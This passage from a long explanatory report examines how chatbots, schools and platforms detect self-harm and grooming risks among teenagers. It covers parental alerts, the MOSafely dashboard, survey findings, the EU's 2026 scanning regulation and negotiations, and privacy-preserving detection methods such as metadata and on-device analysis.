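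Waiting for repetition is dangerous if the first disclosure is already serious. Common Sense Media suspects that ChatGPT's alerts depend too much on an account's history. A better approach is to distinguish vague negative feelings from a specific plan, as one participant said clinicians do, and to treat a plan as serious the first time a teenager mentions it.

Age matters too, though Altman's rule treats a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old alike. The change at 18 is abrupt. According to OpenAI, parental alerts stop when an account leaves the teenage version. Only adults can use Trusted Contact, a feature that lets them choose one person whom OpenAI may notify about a serious suicide concern. Under the UN committee's idea that privacy should grow with maturity, the change would be more gradual. For example, a company might tell a 13-year-old's parents about any explicit statement of self-harm,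 but tell a 17-year-old's parents only about a plan.

The hardest disagreement is about whether home is safe. Most parents would probably respond to an alert by helping, but not every teenager has such a parent. Park and colleagues point out that foster children face more risk online and often have no closely involved parent. If a parent hits their teenager, an alert may cause the harm it was meant to prevent. A school counsellor might know that a parent is violent, but a chatbot company usually knows only what the teenager has typed.

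### A dashboard that teenagers run themselves

*From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"* (Ma, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSafely, an attempt to give teenagers control in practice. A teenager downloads her data from a platform such as Instagram or X and uploads it to the MOSafely website. Classifiers then search her private messages for sexual risks and cyberbullying, and estimate whether each conversation partner is a stranger, friend, significant other or relative.

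The teenager sees how many risky conversations the system has found and what kind they are. She can open each one and correct its label, for instance by marking an insult as a joke between friends. The system uses her corrections to improve its models. Nobody alerts her parents.

Ma and colleagues report accuracy and F1 for each classifier. F1 combines precision with the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and is high only when both are high.

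| What the classifier judges | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual risk in a single message | 87% | 87% |
| Cyberbullying in a single message | 82% | 82% |
| Risky images | 60% | 89% |
| Sexual risk in a whole conversation | 89% | 90% |
| Cyberbullying in a whole conversation | 68% | 63% |
| Relationship to the conversation partner | 80% | 89% |

The image figures can't both come from the same yes-or-no test. If a classifier is right 60 per cent of the time, its F1 can be at most 2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 40), or 75 per cent, which it reaches when every correct answer identifies a real risk. The two figures may come from different tests, or the classifier may sort images into more than two categories.

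The weak result for bullying would matter a great deal in practice. Suppose a teenager uploads 200 conversations, 10 of which involve bullying, and the classifier correctly judges 68 per cent of the bullying conversations and 68 per cent of the rest. It would find about seven of the 10 and wrongly flag about 61 others, so only about one flag in 10 would be right. She could dismiss the mistakes, though she might stop using the site. If a school received the same flags, a counsellor would have about 61 false alarms about one student.

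### What the experts said

Between November 2023 and April 2024, Ma and colleagues interviewed 33 adults about MOSafely: 10 researchers, 11 practitioners such as teachers and therapists, and 12 people from industry. They had about 20 years of work experience on average. The experts liked the clear layout and that teenagers could correct the software. They disliked the long instructions for downloading data, and one couldn't tell what it meant for an image on the dashboard to "100 per cent" indicate risk.

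Ma and colleagues found five tensions in the interviews. The main one for privacy is that the system needs intimate data to be useful, but asking for it may drive teenagers away. A youth advocate thought the teenagers in most danger might be the least willing to upload their messages, because they know what is in them and aren't ready to show anyone. Experts also pointed out that the system analyses messages from the people teenagers talk to without asking those people. They have no more say when a teenager controls the system than when a school does the monitoring.

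Ma and colleagues recommend that such a system analyse only the message segments it needs, on the teenager's own device where possible, and then tell her when it has deleted them. These steps would reduce what a leak could expose, but they wouldn't give the people she messages a choice about whether their messages are analysed.

It can also be hard to agree on what counts as a risk. One researcher wanted the dashboard to show where a message came from, so that a text from a distant stranger would stand out. But a business owner noted that "I just wanna die" can be a cry for help or just the way some teenagers talk. Letting the teenager decide solves part of this problem, but another expert feared that she could relabel real bullying as teasing.

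The experts also wanted the dashboard to do more than report danger. A police officer asked what the next step would be. Others suggested short lessons about each risk, or a warning before a teenager opens a stranger's message. Ma and colleagues argue that developers should judge such systems by how many problems they help resolve, not how many they detect. One practitioner asked for the detection of suicidal thoughts, which MOSafely's current classifiers don't look for.

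Many of the experts doubted teenagers would use the dashboard. Some thought teenagers had no strong reason to, and an education administrator expected them to fear looking like geeks. Another expert suggested that parents might require it before letting a child join a social network. That would get more teenagers to sign up, but it would leave them little control because they would have to upload their messages.

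The last tension was that experts most trusted a non-profit to run such a system, but non-profits struggle to find funding. If schools had to pay, the richest schools would buy it first, and the data used to improve the classifiers would come mainly from affluent teenagers.

Ma and colleagues interviewed no teenagers for this study, and the experts saw MOSafely only in a video demonstration with simulated data. Teenagers did help design the system. Twenty took part in an early study, and seven advised the team for over a year. But the claim that teenagers won't use MOSafely is a prediction by adults that the team has yet to test.

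### What students, parents and school staff think

Surveys give some idea of how common these views are. In *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity*, Burke, Triplett and colleagues (2024) asked 529 people in October 2019 about schools that scan students' public posts. They scored perceived benefit, perceived risk and support, with higher scores meaning more of each.

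| Group | People | Benefits (3–21) | Risks (3–21) | Overall support (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | 41 | 16.9 | 12.2 | 4.8 |
| Teachers | 77 | 16.9 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| Parents | 205 | 16.4 | 13.6 | 4.9 |
| Young adults aged 18–22 | 206 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 3.8 |

Young adults supported monitoring less than any other group did, but their average was close to the neutral score of 4, and many were strongly for or against it. One supporter wrote that bullied children hardly talk to anyone, while one opponent said they would stop using social media if monitored.

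People who weren't heterosexual supported monitoring less than those who were, by 4.0 to 4.6. Respondents from racial and ethnic minorities saw more risk than white respondents but didn't differ significantly in overall support. About a third of the young adults mentioned privacy in their written answers, compared with 13 per cent of parents. School administrators mentioned it slightly more often than young adults did, so they seem aware of the problem.

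The survey used online panels rather than a representative sample, and it used young adults as proxies for younger teenagers. A 21-year-old may remember school monitoring with either more or less sympathy than a 15-year-old who is living with it.

In *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk*, Adrian, Coifman and colleagues (2020) recruited 111 students at one private high school in the Pacific Northwest. The students shared social media data and gave their views on a system that estimates suicide risk from posts. Nine school staff separately tried its dashboard with made-up data.

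The staff rated the dashboard about 3.7 out of 5 for acceptability and 3.8 for feasibility. Its usability score was 54 out of 100, well below the 70 that counts as acceptable. Everyone found the at-risk students and their risk levels, but only about half managed to flag the worrying posts. A counsellor who can see a high score but not the reason for it has little information to guide a conversation with the student.

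Students saw some promise in the system as another option for people who were struggling. They worried more about how school staff would handle the information than about sharing data with a company. One predicted that students who didn't trust the system to keep their information confidential would stop using social media, leaving the system with nothing to analyse. Another was afraid it would misread the jokes about suicide that teenagers make to relieve stress. All of them had agreed to take part and received $30, so the study probably missed the students who objected most strongly.

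### Why consent protects so little

Asking for a teenager's permission seems the obvious way to give them a say. Adrian and colleagues did this fairly well. They presented the study at an assembly, sent parents a letter that let them opt their children out, and included only students who agreed. Students could refuse and lose only the $30 for taking part.

A student can't easily refuse her school's monitoring when she needs the monitored account for homework. Burke and colleagues note that schools often monitor students' social media without their consent and sometimes without their knowledge. If a school did offer a choice, some students would opt out because they were in danger, and staff might start to treat a refusal as a warning sign.

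Schools and companies often ask the parents for consent instead of asking the teenager. This makes sense for a young child, but a parent who consents for a 16-year-old may also be the person who will receive the alert, which gives a controlling parent a strong reason to agree. A teenager's legal right to consent for herself doesn't help much if a parent demands that she agree.

A teenager can unlink her ChatGPT account from a parent's, but the parent gets a notice. In a safe home, the notice may start a useful conversation. But a teenager who is afraid of her father may leave the accounts linked because she knows he will find out.

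Nobody asks the conversation partner for permission. One expert in the MOSafely study compared the problem to recording a phone call, which is legal in some American states and illegal in others. A company could ask every partner, but the request would reveal that someone is monitoring the teenager, and it would warn an adult who was grooming her.

Consent from the people a teenager messages matters less for some dangers than for others. Software can look for suicidal thoughts in what the teenager writes and ignore most of the replies. But bullying and grooming often appear in the other person's messages, so a system that skipped everyone who hadn't consented would miss much of both. Schools and companies therefore need limits that protect people whether or not they have consented.

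### Four alternatives in an unsafe home

Suppose a 15-year-old has linked her ChatGPT account with her father's. She types that he has hit her again and that she wants to die. Most proposals for giving teenagers more say work well in a loving home, so her case is a harder test of them.

Clear notice would tell a teenager who might receive an alert about her. If a chatbot reminded her while she was typing, she could stop before her parents learned anything. But then she might get no help, so the notice should also give her a way to reach someone else.

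Graded responses depend on how serious the risk is. Ma and colleagues suggest that a system might privately prompt a teenager to think again when the risk is minor, and would direct them to a crisis line when it is severe. They would let teenagers choose in advance how much support they want. Participants in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* also suggested a direct chat with a human professional. These steps would suit the 15-year-old, because nobody at home would hear about them.

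When the danger is serious enough to tell an adult, Altman's rule is to contact the parents first and the authorities only if that fails. But if a teenager says her father is violent, he would probably be the one who answers. The rule needs an exception for teenagers who name a parent as the danger. A human reviewer who reads the conversation would be well placed to apply it, which is one of the better arguments for human review, even though it reduces privacy. But a reviewer who sees only the latest chat won't know to apply the exception if she described the violence in an earlier one.

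Even an emergency call could go wrong. Officers sent to check on a suicidal girl need to know what she wrote about her father, because he may be the one who opens the door.

A company can also state the concern without quoting the message. OpenAI already does this, and Meta's alerts about chats with its AI leave out the exact message, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*. Some parents would like more detail; one participant in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* wanted a summary of what the chat was about and why the system had flagged it, so that parents could ask the right questions.

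If the alert left out the 15-year-old's words, her father would not read her accusation in it. But he would still know something was wrong, and he could take her phone and read the chat. A summary would be worse, since an accurate one would have to mention him.

Letting her choose a trusted adult would come closest to solving her problem, because she could name an aunt or a school counsellor to receive alerts instead of her father. ChatGPT allows only one linked parent at a time, so if her mother is safe, she could already keep alerts from her father by linking with her mother first. But a teenager with no safe parent can't use Trusted Contact to choose another relative until she is an adult.

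Friends could help by listening to a teenager and encouraging them to tell someone. *Teen Talk* (2024) found that teenagers sought advice about their experiences on social media from strangers on a peer support site, and it recommends that designers make peers easier to reach. But it would be unfair to make another teenager responsible for a suicide alert, and some teenagers on Reddit said they used chatbots partly to avoid burdening their friends.

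Letting teenagers choose which adult is alerted is risky because a man who is grooming a girl might persuade her to name him. A company could reduce this risk by checking who the adult is, or by offering a trained crisis counsellor to anyone who has nobody suitable. Some teenagers would also be too embarrassed to name loving parents, who might then not learn of the danger in time to lock away medicines.

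One compromise would be to alert parents by default but let a teenager choose an approved adult to receive the alerts instead. This would work for a girl whose father hits her only if the company didn't tell him about the change.

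## Should private messages be scanned for grooming?

Asking a groomer for consent would warn him, so detecting grooming automatically means analysing some people's messages without their consent. A company could scan everyone's conversations to find the few in which an adult is preparing to abuse a child, or scan only those of people already under suspicion. The European Union has been arguing about this choice since 2022, and its negotiators plan to meet again on 8 December 2026.

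### Why a conversation is harder to judge than a picture

Hash matching checks images against a list of pictures that someone has already confirmed show abuse. There is no such list for grooming conversations, so a classifier has to infer an adult's intent from the words and perhaps from who is writing to whom.

Much of what a groomer writes is harmless by itself. He might praise a girl's drawings, ask whether her parents check her phone and complain that nobody understands him either. Later he asks her to keep the friendship secret, brings up sex and requests a photograph. An art teacher might also praise her drawings, and a boyfriend her own age might send all of these messages. A classifier that flags a conversation only after the sexual request will raise fewer false alarms, but by then the girl may already have sent the picture.

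Whether messages legally count as grooming also depends on facts that they may not contain. EU criminal law covers an adult who proposes online to meet a child below the age of sexual consent for sex and then takes a step towards the meeting. It also covers an adult who asks such a child for sexual images of the child. The age of consent is 14 in Germany and 17 in Ireland, so a 19-year-old who arranges to meet a 16-year-old for sex could be committing a crime in Ireland but not in Germany.

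Researchers struggle to get realistic examples because police and companies can't freely share children's conversations. In PAN 2012, an academic competition to identify sexual predators in chat logs, the predators had been writing to adult volunteers who posed as children. The winning entry found 79 per cent of the predators, and 98 per cent of the people it flagged were predators. That is impressive, but the ordinary chats came from different websites than the predators' chats, so the software may partly have learned to tell the websites apart. An adult volunteer also probably answers a groomer differently than a frightened 13-year-old would.

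Because grooming is rare, false positives are a bigger problem, as they are with suicide alerts. A service might carry 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which involve grooming. If its classifier caught 80 of those and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the others, reviewers would receive 80 real cases and about 10,000 innocent conversations a day. Less than 1 per cent of the flagged conversations would involve grooming.

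If the service scanned only conversations between an adult and a likely child who don't seem to know each other, it would scan 200,000 conversations, including 90 of the 100 with grooming. The same classifier would flag 72 real cases and about 200 innocent ones, which raises precision to about 26 per cent. The service would miss eight more groomers than before, probably including some who had lied about their age.

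Microsoft told the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, that its grooming detector was 88 per cent accurate, meaning that reviewers confirmed about 88 of every 100 conversations it flagged. To match that rate while catching 80 groomers, the imaginary service could wrongly flag only about one innocent conversation in 900,000. A detector might achieve this by flagging only blatant cases, but the 88 per cent figure doesn't measure how many groomers the detector misses.

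### How the EU's exemption lapsed and returned

EU law has protected the confidentiality of electronic communications since 2002. In December 2020 the rules began to cover messaging apps and webmail, so companies could no longer lawfully scan messages for abuse, as some had been doing. The EU passed a temporary exemption, or derogation, in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026.

The Commission then proposed extending the exemption by another two years. The European Parliament wanted a much narrower exemption and could not reach an agreement with the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. On 26 March 2026 Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, and the exemption lapsed eight days later.

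In June the government chairing the Council suggested that the Council adopt the proposal despite Parliament's rejection. Its note, the Council of the EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026), acknowledged that this would be unprecedented. The Council adopted the proposal on 2 July, which sent it back to Parliament for a second reading, where rejecting or amending a law requires a majority of all members, not just of those voting. Parliament amended the text on 9 July, and the Council gave its final approval on 23 July, as CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* reported. The new exemption, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, runs until 3 April 2028.

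### What the 2026 regulation allows

The regulation lifts the confidentiality rules for companies that choose to scan, but doesn't require any company to do so. Companies that scan still need a legal basis under the GDPR. Reuter (2026) notes in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan voluntarily.

Companies may look for known abuse images, new ones and grooming, but they may not scan audio. The operative articles of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) set these conditions:

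- The company must use the least privacy-intrusive technology that the industry has.
- Software that scans text must not be able to deduce the substance of a message. It may only detect patterns that point to possible abuse.
- Software that looks for grooming may use only relevant key indicators and objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child.
- A person must confirm suspected grooming, or a suspected new abuse image, before the company reports it to the police or a child-protection organisation.
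- The company may keep data about suspected abuse only as long as strictly necessary, and never for more than 12 months after identifying it.
- Users must be able to complain to the company and to go to court.
- The company must publish a report every year with the number and rate of false positives for each technology, and must count grooming cases separately from images.

A company must also carry out an impact assessment and consult its data protection authority before it starts scanning. Companies that were already scanning have eight months to complete the consultation if they began it promptly.

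These limits are stricter than the ones American schools face when they buy monitoring software. For example, no federal privacy law requires the monitoring company Gaggle to publish its error rate.

The rule against deducing a message's substance is difficult to apply to grooming, because software that recognises a request for secrecy has to process what the sentence means. Under a strict reading, companies could use little more than keywords and traffic patterns, such as an adult account that contacts dozens of children, while a loose reading would let a large language model process every word as long as it produced only a score. The regulation requires the Commission to request guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. The Board's interpretation may affect teenagers' privacy more than the wording of the rule does.

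An age difference is a sensible risk factor, but a 40-year-old can hide it by registering as 16. A company could estimate everyone's age from their behaviour, as OpenAI does, but it would then have to analyse more data about more people to scan fewer messages.

Teenagers can also become suspects. The regulation leaves consensual sexual activity between young people to national law, but a classifier that looks for new abuse images could flag a picture that a 16-year-old sends to her boyfriend. The rule on human confirmation would keep a mistaken flag from going straight to the police, but it would also require a stranger to look at the picture.

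A user whose messages are flagged by mistake might never find out. Companies must tell all their users that they scan, but they have to notify an individual user only if they remove that user's content, block the account or suspend a service. If a reviewer reads a conversation and finds nothing wrong, the company doesn't have to tell either person in it. Few people will complain about an error they don't know about, so a company that counted only successful complaints as false positives would publish a very low error rate.

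The regulation does not apply to messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". This encryption allows only the sender and the recipient to read a message, not the service carrying it. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), which marks the changes made in July, shows that Parliament added the exclusion. The words "will be" appear to rule out scanning a message on the sender's phone just before encryption.

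The exemption therefore doesn't cover chats on WhatsApp or Signal. A groomer who meets a girl in an unencrypted chat can ask her to continue on WhatsApp, and a classifier could then check only their first messages. But encryption also protects children. According to the regulation's preamble, victims need confidential communication to reach a trusted adult or an organisation that can help them.

### What scanning finds

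Companies send many of their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, which passes them to the police in the relevant country. In 2024 the center received about 546,000 reports worldwide of online enticement, the American category that includes grooming, up from about 187,000 in 2023. Part of the rise probably reflects a 2024 American law that requires companies to report enticement.

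In 2024, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports from the American centre about people's online activity and found that about 99,000 of them, just under half, were not relevant under German criminal law. Not all of these were classifier errors, since a company may report a picture that is illegal in the United States but legal in Germany. The reports also cover all kinds of online services and mostly concern images, so the figures are weak evidence about grooming.

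An earlier period without the exemption suggests how much detection depends on it. When the confidentiality rules began to cover messaging in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU. Reports to the American centre about the EU fell by 58 per cent over the following months. Scanning clearly produces a large share of reports, but the fall doesn't show how many more children came to harm, because several reports may concern the same old image and some don't lead to anyone being identified.

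In its June note, the Council warned that the 2026 gap was also endangering children. To test this, researchers would need to compare the number of children police identified before, during and after the gap. Under the new regulation, each country must publish yearly figures for reports received, children identified and offenders convicted, starting in the summer of 2027. But countries don't have to report grooming separately from images, so even if they all comply, nobody will be able to tell from the figures how many children grooming classifiers helped to protect.

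Companies have to publish their own first reports around the end of January 2027 on a standard form, which should be an improvement. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, pointed out that the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning gives no clear answer on whether mass scanning is proportionate.

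### Scanning everyone or scanning suspects

The permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022, would replace the exemption. The Commission's proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including on encrypted services, but neither the Council nor Parliament accepted that. According to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), the remaining dispute was whether companies may voluntarily scan all users' messages or must scan those of suspicious users.

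The governments disagree among themselves. A leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026 recorded that at least nine wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. France and Hungary called grooming a red line. Several other countries would leave it out, and some want scanning only for known images. Italy had already objected in November 2025 to using mass scanning to find new material or to "sift through chats" for grooming, in a statement that the Council of the EU published.

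Parliament's negotiators want searches to target individual users, require a judge's permission, and look only for known material, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026).

| | Temporary law until April 2028 | Permanent law that at least nine governments want | Permanent law that Parliament's negotiators want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose private messages? | Any user's, if not end-to-end encrypted | Any user's; encryption still in dispute | Specific users' |
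| Who decides to search? | The company | The company | A judge |
| Known abuse images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New abuse images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grooming | Yes | Yes | No |

One argument for scanning everyone's messages is that victims may not report the abuse. A girl who thinks she is in love may not see herself as a victim, and a boy who is being blackmailed with a naked picture may be too ashamed to tell anyone. If neither speaks, the police have no suspect to name in a request for a judge's approval. A classifier could provide the first sign of abuse. In 2024, European police chiefs warned in a joint declaration published by Europol, the EU's police agency, that companies need to be able to identify abuse on their services and report it.

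Child-protection groups want the permanent law soon. In December 2025, a coalition quoted by Eurochild, a network of children's organisations, called for a lasting legal basis for detecting all forms of child sexual abuse, including grooming. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, urged Ireland on 2 December to secure an agreement "without delay". *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Ireland's Children's Rights Alliance also wants permanent rules but asked for a balance with online privacy.

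These groups can point to a serious gap in Parliament's position. A judge could let a company search a suspect's messages for known abuse images, but the company could not run a grooming classifier on them. If the suspect were persuading a girl to take a new picture, the search would not detect it. The police could investigate the suspect in other ways, but only if they already had a reason to.

Some arguments for general scanning are weaker. According to the German cable, Spain's representative mentioned that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Videos that outsiders can find are probably public, and a company can find those without reading private messages. The June note treated public content separately for this reason and proposed a simpler procedure for it.

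The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor made the main case against general scanning in July 2022. In a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal, they concluded that scanning private messages for grooming went beyond what was necessary and proportionate, and recommended removing it from the proposal. They were assessing scanning ordered by an authority, but the intrusion and error rates they objected to would be much the same if a company scanned by choice.

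Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, similarly told Reuter that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because the company does it voluntarily. The teenager and her friends have no choice about whether their messages are scanned. The association would allow searches only with a judge's order, against named suspects and for known material.

The EU's Court of Justice may have to decide whether general scanning is legal. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, told Rudl that a law permitting mass surveillance would not survive in court. The preamble to the temporary regulation partly supports her argument, because it describes permanent, indiscriminate analysis of all users' communications as an interference with the right to confidentiality. An interference can still be lawful if it is necessary and proportionate, but governments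 will find a permanent law harder to defend than a temporary exemption.

Nearly 600 cybersecurity and privacy researchers urged the EU in an open letter to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Patrick Breyer is a former member of Parliament who campaigns against the law.

The evidence that detection works is much stronger for known abuse images than for grooming. A match with a confirmed abuse image is rarely a false alarm, whereas nobody outside the companies can yet check how often a grooming classifier is right. But detecting grooming could help a particular child most, because it might stop the abuse before any image exists.

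A compromise would be to decide whose messages to scan using information that is less private than the messages themselves. If an adult sends friend requests to 60 children in a week and most of them block him, the company has a reason to suspect him without reading his messages. It could then ask a judge for permission to scan them. This would still miss a groomer who targets one child he knows from a sports club.

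The June compromise moved some way towards this. It proposed orders against "specific users" rather than "suspects", a term with a fixed meaning in criminal law. Depending on how lawmakers define these users, an order could cover one account or everyone in a large chat group. The compromise also let companies keep searching private content voluntarily. They would have to notify a new EU centre against child abuse, and national authorities could suspend the searches. Parliament remained very critical of such searches, even those for known images.

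### Scanning on the phone before encryption

End-to-end encryption keeps the service from reading a message in transit, but the text is readable on the sender's phone before it is sent. Client-side scanning software checks pictures and messages on the phone at that point and can report a match to the company or another outsider. The encryption itself remains intact, so supporters argue that a service could detect abuse without weakening it.

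In August 2021 Apple announced a similar system. iPhones would compare the digital fingerprints of photos with those of known abuse images before uploading the photos to iCloud, Apple's storage service, and Apple would learn of matches only after there were about 30. Within weeks, researchers had produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

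*Bugs in Our Pockets*, a 2021 paper by Abelson, Anderson and other prominent security researchers, sets out the main objections. It argues that scanning on phones amounts to bulk interception carried out on everybody's device. Once the software is on every phone, a government could demand that it search for other things, such as political leaflets, and users could not easily check what it was searching for. Attackers could also exploit the software, for example by designing a harmless-looking picture that triggers a report and sending it to someone they want to get into trouble.

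Other experts think engineers can manage these risks. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued in 2022 that several child-protection organisations in different countries could vouch for the list of images, so that no single government could add to it. The Internet Watch Foundation also thinks matching against known images is effective and preserves privacy.

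Levy and Robinson's safeguard would help less with grooming than with a list of pictures, which people can inspect. A grooming classifier has no such list, and even its developers may not be able to explain why it flagged a particular chat. A groomer who had the classifier on his own phone could also test different wordings until the classifier missed one. False reports would come from conversations that both people had good reason to think nobody else could read.

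The objection to scanning private messages for grooming is mainly to reports sent from the phone to other people. Software that warns only the teenager raises fewer problems.

### The negotiations in December 2026

By the end of June, negotiators had agreed on almost all of the permanent law except detection (Tar, 2026, *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law*). Another round of talks in late September also ended without agreement on scanning private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*).

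Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, then considered taking the matter to the leaders of Parliament's political groups. According to the German cable, this was because most of Parliament's negotiators had become too rigid. Rudl reported that the plan worried Gregorová and that the Irish presidency denied contacting the group leaders.

A newer Irish proposal, leaked on 1 December, reopened the question of encryption. The German Bar Association warned that under the proposal, the rules on voluntary scanning would no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. Reuter reported that this might allow companies to scan messages on phones.

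The temporary regulation excludes encrypted messages even when a company wants to scan them. By June, the negotiators had provisionally agreed on a different protection, under which a company would not have to decrypt messages or create access to them. This would protect a service such as Signal, which doesn't want to scan, but it might not protect the users of a company that chose to scan messages on their phones.

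The presidency's latest idea combines voluntary scanning with broader orders from the authorities. In Reuter's article, Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft called this "ridiculous", arguing that doing both is not a compromise between mass surveillance and targeted measures. A supporter could reply that voluntary scanning might find unknown offenders, while an order would reach suspects on services that don't scan.

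The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a mandate for the next round of negotiations on 8 December. If the negotiators fail again, companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages under the temporary regulation until 3 April 2028. The Commission's report on how the regulation has worked is due in early 2028, so lawmakers would have only a few months to use its findings before the exemption expires again.

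## How can a system detect risk while collecting less?

Risk detection exposes teenagers' intimate data in two ways. A developer needs examples from many teenagers to train the classifier, and the running system then has to analyse what a particular teenager writes. Some privacy methods protect the people in the training examples and others reduce what the running system collects, but protecting one group does little for the other. For example, a company could train a grooming classifier without seeing any private messages, then use it to analyse every message its users send.

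### Reading fewer messages

A system can collect less by analysing only the passages it needs, but those often include more than the worrying sentence. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) studied Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents. They tested classifiers on 7,525 messages that other people had sent to the donors, including 40 that human readers had judged to be harassment.

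The researchers' own classifier, a large language model, received each message along with the 50 before it. It found 24 of the 40 and raised 109 false alarms, for a precision of 18 per cent. A standard toxicity classifier that received each message alone found 13 and raised 135 false alarms, for a precision of 9 per cent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the two models differ in many other ways. The toxicity classifier also did worse when it received whole conversations.

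People also struggled to agree on which messages were harmful, even when they could see the ten preceding messages. Each pair of readers agreed on 97 per cent of cases, but mainly because nearly all the messages were harmless. Their agreement scored 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

A developer could have the software read less of each conversation by working in stages. The software would check each new message alone and read earlier ones only if the new one seemed worrying. Lu and colleagues used a second stage for a different purpose, to recheck everything the first had flagged. This cut false alarms from 156 to 109, but both stages received the 50 earlier messages. Giving the first stage fewer messages would keep more of the conversation private, but the software would miss harassment that looks harmless out of context.

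A system can also search for relevant passages and give the model only those. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten language models could predict 80 adolescents' answers to questionnaires about their social lives and mental health from their donated Instagram messages. In one version, software divided a month of messages into passages of about 1,300 characters and gave the model at most 24 of them per questionnaire, roughly ten pages of text.

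When the software searched for phrases teenagers might use in a chat, instead of the questionnaire's own wording, the share of exactly correct answers rose by about 3 percentage points on average, and by 13 points for bad experiences with peers. The software still had to index the whole month of data to find those passages, so this kind of segment-level access limits what reaches a large model or a human reviewer but not what the computer processes.

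Some questions can't be answered from messages. Predictions about social support, belonging, sleep, problematic internet use and comparing oneself with others had almost no relation to which adolescents had reported more of each. The models often inferred from a kind message that the recipient felt supported. Their predictions were better for visible events, such as discrimination or conversations about mental health, but still matched the adolescents' reports only modestly. If a school wants to know whether a student feels supported, asking her is less intrusive than collecting her messages and more likely to give the right answer.

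### Detecting risk without the words

Software can also ignore what people write and analyse only metadata, such as who is talking, how often and how quickly they reply. *Getting Meta* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Instagram conversations that young people had donated and labelled safe or unsafe themselves. On a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations, a classifier using metadata was right 83 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent for one using text. Unsafe conversations tended to be short and one-sided, often because a stranger kept writing after the young person had stopped replying.

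Most conversations are safe, so testing on equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones makes the task look easier than it is. Of the donors' 17,786 labelled conversations, about 13 per cent were unsafe. In 1,000 conversations with that proportion, the metadata classifier would catch about 117 of the 134 unsafe ones and flag about 190 safe ones, so only about 38 per cent of the conversations it flagged would be unsafe. Ali and colleagues also ran a test with the real proportions, and report 95 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 0.66 for unsafe conversations. These results contradict each other, because 95 per cent accuracy would require an F1 of at least about 0.77.

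Metadata worked better than text for identifying harassment but worse for sexual messages, and it tended to miss long conversations with people the teenager knew. The study of risk types left out self-harm because too few donors had flagged it. The donors also supplied one of the most useful pieces of metadata, the relationship between the two people, which a platform would have to guess or ask for.

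Metadata is better suited to deciding where to look more closely than to deciding who is in danger. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), by the British intelligence officials Levy and Robinson, suggests using it this way and warns that it can't show whether the behaviour behind a pattern is harmful. Metadata can also be sensitive, since a list of the people a teenager writes to at two in the morning may reveal a relationship she has kept secret.

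### Keeping the analysis on the phone

With on-device processing, the phone runs the classifier and the content never goes to a server. Apple's Communication Safety feature works this way on children's accounts. When a picture arrives, software on the phone checks it for nudity. If it finds any, it blurs the picture, warns the child and offers ways to get help. A teenager can still choose to look. Instagram introduced a similar feature for private messages in 2024. It also cautions people who are about to send a nude picture. Meta doesn't receive the picture unless someone reports it, so the feature works in end-to-end encrypted chats too.

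Software that analyses a picture on the phone can still alert someone else to it. Apple originally planned to notify parents when a child under 13 viewed or sent a nude picture. Critics warned that this could endanger children with abusive parents. Apple kept the analysis on the phone but dropped the notifications before it launched the feature in December 2021.

*Outside Looking In*, a 2022 report on moderating encrypted services, concludes that analysing metadata on a phone preserves the guarantees of end-to-end encryption if the analysis stays on the device and doesn't store, use or send decrypted messages. A nudity warning uses the decrypted picture, so it needs a separate justification. The best one is that only the person who can already see the picture sees the warning.

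Recognising suicidal language is harder than recognising nudity, and the best language models are too large for a phone. In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) adapted a smaller model to assess stress, depression and suicide risk from social media posts. It ran on an iPhone 15 Pro Max without an internet connection and used about 3 of the phone's 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Task | Menta, on a phone | Two larger models |
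|---|---|---|
| Stress or no stress | 82% | 80% and 82% |
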